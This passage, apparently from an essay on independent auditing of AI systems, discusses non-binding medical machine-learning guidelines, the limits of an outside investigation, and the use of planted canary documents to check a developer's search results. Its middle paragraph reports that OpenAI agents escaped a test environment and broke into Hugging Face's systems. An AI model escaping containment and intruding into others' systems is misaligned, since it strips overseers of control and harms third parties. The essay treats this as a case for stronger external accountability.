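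The US Food and Drug Administration and its fellow regulators in Canada and Britain published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* in 2021. Under its guiding principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients and keep test data independent of training data, taking into account shared patients, shared sites and how the data were acquired. Following these principles could have exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors. But the principles aren't binding, and they don't give outsiders the right to run their own tests.

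Outsiders can have little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The three had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

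A developer that refuses to hand over its data could still run an outsider's searches and return the results. The outsider would have to trust the results or find a way to check them. For example, a third party could add a few known documents to the searchable copy without telling the developer, so that the outsider can see whether the searches return them.
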